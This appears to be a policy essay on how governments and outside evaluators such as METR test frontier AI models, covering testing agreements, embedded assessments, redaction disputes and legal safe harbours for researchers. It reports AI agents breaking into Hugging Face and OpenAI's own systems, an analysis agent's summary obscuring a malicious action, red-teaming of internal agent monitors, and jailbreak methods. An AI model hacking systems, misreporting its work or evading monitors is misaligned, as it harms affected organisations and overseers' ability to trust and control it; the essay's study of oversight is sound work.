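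In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some of the terms. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

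The announcement included no minimum length for a test, no right for CAISI to publish its findings, and no explanation of what would happen if CAISI found something dangerous a week before a launch. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department later removed its page about the agreements.

The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure. These purposes are usually compatible, but they can conflict. For example, if the institute recommends a filter and later tests it, it is partly checking its own advice.

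### The joint tests of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of work with both institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes initial consultations that grew into a continuing partnership, with the institutes given access to the company's systems at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, this access included non-public configurations, internal security information, early safeguards, and data from classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous content.

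A tester who can see a filter's data may learn how close a failed attempt came to getting past it, while an ordinary user learns only that the attempt failed. The tester can also tell the company where the filter is weak. Anthropic used the findings to change its defences.

CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, including their cyber and chemical-biological capabilities. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that this work expanded to product security and to red-teaming ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for users. NIST said CAISI's research and evaluations, done with the UK institute, led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

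These tests seem to have led to fixes largely because the testers came back repeatedly while engineers were still building the safeguards. This is much better than the few days the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both institutes referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the details, so the public learned what the government testers had found mainly from the companies being tested.

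### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer can refuse to give the British institute a model to test before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand. eWeek reports that only selected US organisations could use the model at first, because of its sensitive capabilities, and that the British testers would get it later. They could still find flaws then, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

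American law doesn't require developers to take part either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that CAISI's duties, including its management of the voluntary agreements, are not written into statute. But refusing the American government has become riskier since June 2026, when it showed that it had other ways to act against a company.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied wherever the person lived and included Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had by then spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with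 American interests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July.

The government gave national security as its reason for the controls, and no public account shows that it imposed them because Anthropic had refused a test. But any American developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that the same government can send a letter cutting off its foreign customers and some of its staff. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

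### The executive order of June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design, with AI developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough on the benchmark to be covered.

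The government gets this access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the government helps to choose. The public release can come much later, though many press accounts describe the window as 30 days before public release. If a company gives the government a model on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and the public on 1 June, officials have the model for three months before the public does, provided their access continues. If the company has no partner stage, the order doesn't specify when the window closes.

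An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order's 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly what the EU Code treats as suitable for most evaluations. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still take part.

The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval. The government can therefore examine a model during the window and, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), raise concerns confidentially, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

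The order's threshold depends entirely on cyber capabilities. As worded, the order might not cover a new model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but is no better at hacking than its predecessor. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risks under its own agreements, if the developer allowed it.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and Axios later reported that industry had sent back proposed edits. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present.

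The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory for its rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. For example, a company's lawyer can't check the text to see whether the NSA may keep a copy of a model after the 30 days.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. An official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

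The companies facing the tests helped revise the rules, and researchers outside government and the industry can't check what they changed. Companies normally comment on rules that will affect them, and they did so on the EU Code, but anyone could read the Code's drafts and object to them. Secrecy may also reduce participation, since companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a process whose terms they don't know, as Semafor reports.

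The known details of the framework come from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits staff access to a model during the review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One person told Axios that companies are, in effect, told that they know a new frontier model when they are making one.

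Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can add a filter to a closed model after release, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model. The government can at least test open models afterwards without anyone's permission.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but leaves less time to act on them. A company might be able to tighten a filter in the last few days before launch, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous skill could take much longer. The institutes avoided this problem in 2025 by testing Anthropic's systems during development as well.

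The table compares the institutes' agreements with the framework as the press has described it.

| Term of engagement | Agreements with the two institutes | US framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | Public money; the developer chooses whether to take part | The same, with reviewers from several agencies |
| Access | Often models with few or no safeguards; in 2025 also early safeguards and filter data | Closed models, preferably near release |
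| Time | No published minimum | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Scope | Mainly national security risks | Models over a classified cyber threshold, or with undefined national security risks |
| Publication | No published right to publish; the companies described the 2025 work | Findings confidential; the framework itself unpublished |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific rule in the public summaries | Security rules for staff; no reported rule on conflicts |

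### What public funding doesn't settle

A private tester that gives a developer a bad report may lose the contract, while a government institute keeps its budget but may lose access to the next model. The US institute also benefits from the industry's political support. When Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, threatened the institute in early 2025, support from the technology industry was one of the reasons it survived, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Musk's own company xAI signed a testing agreement with the institute during the same period, so he was leading an effort that could have closed the institute due to test his company.

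OpenAI has since called for a stronger CAISI and wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. This support gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with a company it examines. The proposal may well be good policy even so, and a company that feared government testers would be unlikely to ask for more of them.

CAISI is also weak as an institution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its annual budget as $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By then, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April, the administration hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director and pushed him out within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.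 Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry or the president. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a tester with the president's attention can get a company to act quickly but may find it harder to publish something the president dislikes.

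Governments also want to use the models they test. The Congressional Research Service describes a memorandum, signed three days after the order, in which the president directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the best models widely available to their staff. The NSA, which sets the threshold for covered models, may see a model's ability to break into networks as useful for its own work, though dangerous if criminals can use it. The agency would have good reason to measure that ability accurately, but less reason to ask the developer to remove it.

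A government's priorities also determine what its testers look for. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including evaluations in September 2025 and May 2026 that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause public reports while it carried out the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gizmodo summarises. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

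Members of both parties objected. In a letter released by his office, Republican Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. In August, Democratic Congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing the documentation on testing agreements. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

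Even before the pause, CAISI's published work revealed more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones. CAISI publicly criticised the security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but kept many of its findings on American companies' unreleased models private. There were practical reasons for this, since DeepSeek's models were already public and CAISI had not promised the company confidentiality.

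### The case for secrecy and cooperation

Defenders of close cooperation can point to how much access it has given government testers. Companies have provided models without safeguards and let testers examine unfinished defences. Companies would probably share less if any weakness might appear in a public report before they had fixed it. Publishing a working method for bypassing a filter would also help criminals until the company fixed the filter.

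Governments also know things that private testers can't lawfully know. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, and has deployed it on Claude's traffic. A private red team without security clearances would struggle to judge which technical details would help someone build a bomb. Publishing the full test could reveal those details.

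This is a strong case for keeping a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, and for keeping some weapons tests secret permanently, but it doesn't justify keeping the terms of testing secret. Knowing that officials had a model for nine working days or saw its reasoning doesn't enable anyone to attack it. The 2025 tests involved deep access and fixes, and both companies still described the arrangement publicly afterwards.

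The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers. The reported storage rules and access logs should help, but outside security experts can't judge whether they are good enough without seeing them.

Cooperation speeds up repairs only when the company wants to make them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. If another developer received the same findings and launched anyway, the known terms of the American and British arrangements would not require it to fix the flaw or tell its customers. At each launch, the institutes could report how long they had tested the model, which version they had seen and whether any serious problem remained unfixed, without revealing how to exploit it.

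## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside testers, including government ones, access a model through an interface that the developer provides. In an embedded assessment, evaluators instead get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. In a September 2026 paper on how to run such assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe two pilots, both led by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026 and the second at OpenAI in July and August.

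Remote testers can send a model thousands of prompts without learning what the developer allows that model to do inside the company. Developers now use their strongest models as agents that write code, run experiments and help train other models. The danger from these agents depends on what each one has permission to do, which software monitors it, and whether anyone reads the alerts. A developer could build a replica of this setup for remote testers, but the testers couldn't easily tell whether it matched the real system, which changes whenever engineers add a tool or a new model.

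A company's policy might say that an engineer reviews every serious alert about an internal agent within an hour. A remote tester can read the policy, but an embedded evaluator can also go through a month of alerts, find that those raised after midnight waited until morning, and ask the engineer on duty why. She might explain that the night shift lost its only reviewer in the spring, which no document mentions. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining evidence from systems, interviews and records because each is a check on the other two.

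On-site inspection is routine in some other industries. American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food without a federal inspector present, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. METR needed an invitation, but the law gives these inspectors the right to be on site, and the draft SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the same right at AI companies.

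### Three weeks at Anthropic

One METR employee spent three weeks on site, red-teaming part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The evaluator could test live systems and learn how the company's infrastructure fitted together. The evaluator examined which agent activity the monitors covered and how accurately they assessed it. METR's public account doesn't mention testing whether alerts reached a suitable reviewer in time.

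The engagement was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. The public account doesn't describe any procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings, including one within 24 hours.

METR included the results in a broader report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it could publish without the companies' approval. It had less freedom to publish in its later work at OpenAI. But METR acknowledged that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which claims have more support than the report shows.

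METR's website now also lists a red-teaming exercise on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second pilot investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and later to provide a more complete set, which brought the total to six days.

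OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the team had seven questions to answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives the start date as 26 June, although almost all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

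The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Staff answered questions and collected extra data on request. But the team had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether the model behaved differently.

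Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, noted that these agents were mostly copies of an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. They also pointed to a footnote about an agent whose summary didn't make clear that one action was malicious. METR had no specific evidence that this was intentional. Even so, OpenAI was the company under investigation, and it had supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analyzing it.

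METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI and METR agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

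METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is better evidence of the pressure on invited evaluators than anything their critics have produced, because METR is describing pressure on its own work.

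One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Others thought the team far too small and the questions too narrow, but still preferred the report to having only OpenAI's account. The second view seems fairer, because three outsiders read a large body of evidence and described its limits. Their report is useful on what the agents did in those few days, but it can't show whether OpenAI's response was adequate, because OpenAI didn't let them examine that response.

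According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation should let investigators run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see which ones had caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can get basic facts to the public sooner.

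### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of internal risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment. Kalkar and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to growing public and political pressure.

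Amodei also proposed that a company could redact material from a report if it was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

This would be a considerable change from earlier practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, under terms that METR had agreed to before Anthropic announced its new policy. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If a company uses such a veto, however, the public may not learn that the review existed. METR expects different terms in future.

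Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by mid-October Anthropic had given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create what Kalkar and colleagues call a "full-service evaluation practice". A large consultancy can hire and train evaluators much faster than a small non-profit, and a shortage of evaluators is one of the main obstacles to embedded assessment. But because Anthropic helped create the practice, it would have to show that it could operate without Anthropic's money and support to meet the EU Code's definition of independence. It would be better placed to assess Anthropic's competitors, if they trusted it with their secrets.

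### The evidence Anthropic removed

Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these evaluations. One example of this problem is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

METR had far more time than in either pilot. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of models, mostly for data analysis.

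METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and state whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. In the first paragraph of its report, METR said that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

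Readers can therefore examine only the public part of the argument, which includes Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That range is wide enough to support estimates as different as 1.3 and 2.5. The evidence that is not public might help settle the matter, although METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides very uncertain.

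In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted part of the discussion. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to slow AI development, and readers largely have to trust METR on it.

Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one. If the evidence showed which uses of AI had saved the most research time, competitors could copy them, and a report meant to warn about rapid progress could speed it up. But the same reasoning could justify withholding almost anything informative about how fast a company is moving, and the company applying it has a financial interest in secrecy.

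Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, makes the case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor's brief opinion is useful because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. An AI evaluator's opinion depends much more on personal judgement, and other experts can't challenge that judgement or build standards from it unless they see the evidence.

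Cotra's argument seems stronger as a general rule, though Anthropic may well be right about particular details. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. The public would then no longer depend on METR's judgement alone, and competitors would learn nothing useful.

Anthropic didn't suppress METR's criticism. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over that review, yet the disagreement appeared in the review's summary. This fits Amodei's rule that companies shouldn't remove unfavourable findings, though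 the rule lets them remove commercially sensitive evidence behind those findings. The formal redaction right in METR's agreement was broader, covering all non-public information.

Much of this nuance is lost when others repeat the result. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, attributes the estimate to "an independent monitoring group". The phrase is defensible, since METR is outside Anthropic and took none of its money, but readers can't learn from it that Anthropic controlled which evidence the public could see.

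The table compares METR's three longest engagements inside the two companies.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | One person, three weeks | Three people, six days | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | The agents' behaviour in one incident, within dates set by OpenAI | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
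| Access | Live monitoring systems | Messages, transcripts and staff, but not the main model | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report |
| Control of the text | No company approval needed for METR's broader report, which omits some context without marking it | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |

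### Better terms

Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would give evaluators more control. They start with access parity, which means evaluators can see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. (Alignment researchers try to make models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.) The developer should grant requests for further relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. At a minimum, evaluators should examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and the models' alignment.

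Parity with staff access is a good standard because nobody has to predict every file an evaluator might need, but a company can meet it while withholding what an evaluation requires. When OpenAI withdrew the main Hugging Face model from its own researchers, METR had the same access they did and couldn't run the test it needed. After a serious incident, investigators may need more access than ordinary staff have.

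The paper recommends continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. If the developer decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them mainly when it expects a good result. Evaluators who are always present can also check whether a fix still works three months later. Until there are enough evaluators for continuous assessment, the paper suggests regular reviews with no fixed end date.

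Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. They would have editorial control, but the developer could correct factual errors and would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The report would state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it would adopt, by when, and why it had rejected the others.

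Suppose a report says that staff reviewed only 40 per cent of serious alerts within a day, and names the software that sorts them. Under a narrow redaction right, the company could remove the software's name, because it might help an intruder, but would have to leave the figure. Under the broader terms METR had at both companies in the second half of 2026, the company could remove the whole sentence, because none of it was public. Even a narrow right leaves room for argument, since the company might call the figure commercially sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for a neutral arbitrator in disputes over access would be just as useful in such disputes over redaction.

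Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use the clause after the worst results, so the paper's recommendations rightly favour a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

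The paper proposes a way to escalate serious problems. A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would have to oversee the response to each finding. If the response was inadequate or the problem especially serious, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, they could eventually go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies may resist this last step while assessments remain voluntary, even though it matters most then because no regulator has its own right to see the evidence. They would therefore preserve individual evaluators' whistleblower rights and add a contractual safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

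The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators whose general standard is called AEF-1, endorsed embedded assessments in 2026 and set minimum conditions for their credibility. Charnock and colleagues draw on its statement when they say that evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control of their reports;
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest;
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developer;
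- accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

METR's refusal of payment largely meets the last two conditions. The first is harder to reconcile with its work at OpenAI or its autumn assessment at Anthropic, because an evaluator doesn't have full editorial control if its client can delete any non-public fact. The condition on commercial ties is probably the hardest for Accenture's practice to meet, and whether it does depends on how much other business the firm does with Anthropic.

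### Secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about letting outside evaluators into their offices. An evaluator who came to study alert systems might overhear a conversation about a new training method, or pick up tacit knowledge, such as how the engineers approach a difficult problem. Employees may also tell a friendly visitor things they haven't told their managers. These conversations are useful for finding safety problems, but they make it much harder for a company to control what information gets out.

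Access limits and activity logs help with on-site evaluators as they do with remote testers, and Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from banks, nuclear plants and courts. Evaluators can use company laptops, sit away from unrelated projects, and have their notes checked before taking them away. A cooling-off period could stop them from joining a competitor soon afterwards. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave directly for a competitor.

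Attackers can also target evaluation groups. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents are a reason to be careful about sending secrets to small organisations, and they strengthen the case for embedded work, in which the most sensitive material can stay on the developer's own machines.

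Overly strict security rules can weaken an assessment. A company that holds an evaluator's notes can see which questions worry the evaluator, and an escort in every interview will discourage staff from speaking frankly. It would be better to check notes for secrets only when they leave the building, and to have this done by someone outside the teams being assessed.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might fear that people suing it could obtain an evaluator's private report, while a competitor that refused all evaluators would have no such report to hand over. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of a legal demand and seek confidential treatment, but they can't override a court. The risk puts companies that volunteer for embedded assessment at a disadvantage, which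 is a strong argument for making it compulsory for all the leading developers.

### Keeping a distance

An evaluator who shares an office with engineers for a year may come to accept their view of which risks are realistic. Kalkar and colleagues see early signs of industry capture in the growing tendency to treat independent verifiers as "embedded" assessors. They worry that evaluation on the developers' terms will begin to seem normal.

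The evidence so far is mixed. METR contradicted Anthropic in public after eleven weeks inside the company, so close contact doesn't automatically make evaluators timid. But after only six days at OpenAI, METR was weighing how its wording might affect future invitations. That pressure came from its need for access, not from friendship with the staff. A permanent placement inside a company could relieve the pressure if the evaluator had a guaranteed two-year term, because it could publish a harsh report without fear of losing access the next month. If the company could cancel access at any time, the pressure could grow, because the evaluator would have more to lose with each month of accumulated knowledge.

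Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, as the American nuclear regulator does with its inspectors, and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Rotation requires replacements, who each have to learn the company's systems. Placing a team the size of METR's autumn team at each of five developers would take 12 or 13 full-time people, not counting replacements. Where rotation isn't feasible, the paper suggests that colleagues who work outside the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers would need access to the unredacted evidence, because without it they could check little more than the wording.

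## Researchers who test without an invitation

METR could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies invited it. Academics, journalists, security researchers and hobbyists test AI products without asking permission, usually through ordinary customer accounts, and no developer selects or pays them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls a developer's contractors "second-party" evaluators. It defines third parties as evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Under these definitions, a firm that OpenAI pays to attack its model is external but not a third party. The report adds that thousands of people are willing to evaluate models, far more than any company could hire, and that their backgrounds are more varied than those of the companies' own staff.

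### A customer's view of the model

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in models after release. Some researchers got past safeguards by using languages with little training text. Others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

But customers see very little of how a system works. When a request fails, they can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused, or the interface cut off the answer.

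Researchers who test without an invitation may not know about restrictions on the product they are testing. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a covert limit on its use for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anyone who measured the model's research skills under that limit could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

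Adan and colleagues set the condition that testers have the means to continue over time. Uninvited researchers often can't meet it, because a company can close their accounts. Partly for this reason, many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this research in 2024 concerned either Llama or OpenAI's models, so other companies' products got less scrutiny.

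### Bans and hacking laws

When Longpre and colleagues reviewed leading companies' terms of service, most forbade jailbreaking and let the company close an account without giving a reason. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a contributor to their paper, who had shown that it reproduced other people's images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

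Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. How either law applies to jailbreaks is unclear. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

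Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. But *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a 2026 review by the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that the policy creates no enforceable right. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue. Copyright law has an exemption for security research, but the exemption gives no protection under other laws.

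Both protections are for *security* research, which may not include showing that a chatbot gives racist answers or encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

It is hard to say how much research these threats have prevented. Longpre et al. rely on informal discussions with colleagues, which they acknowledge leave out people who were too worried to start. At a 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection.

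### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers. The first is a **legal safe harbour**, in which the developer would not sue under either law, would waive the terms of service that forbid the research, and would publicly confirm a researcher's good faith if someone else sued. The second is a **technical safe harbour**, in which the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

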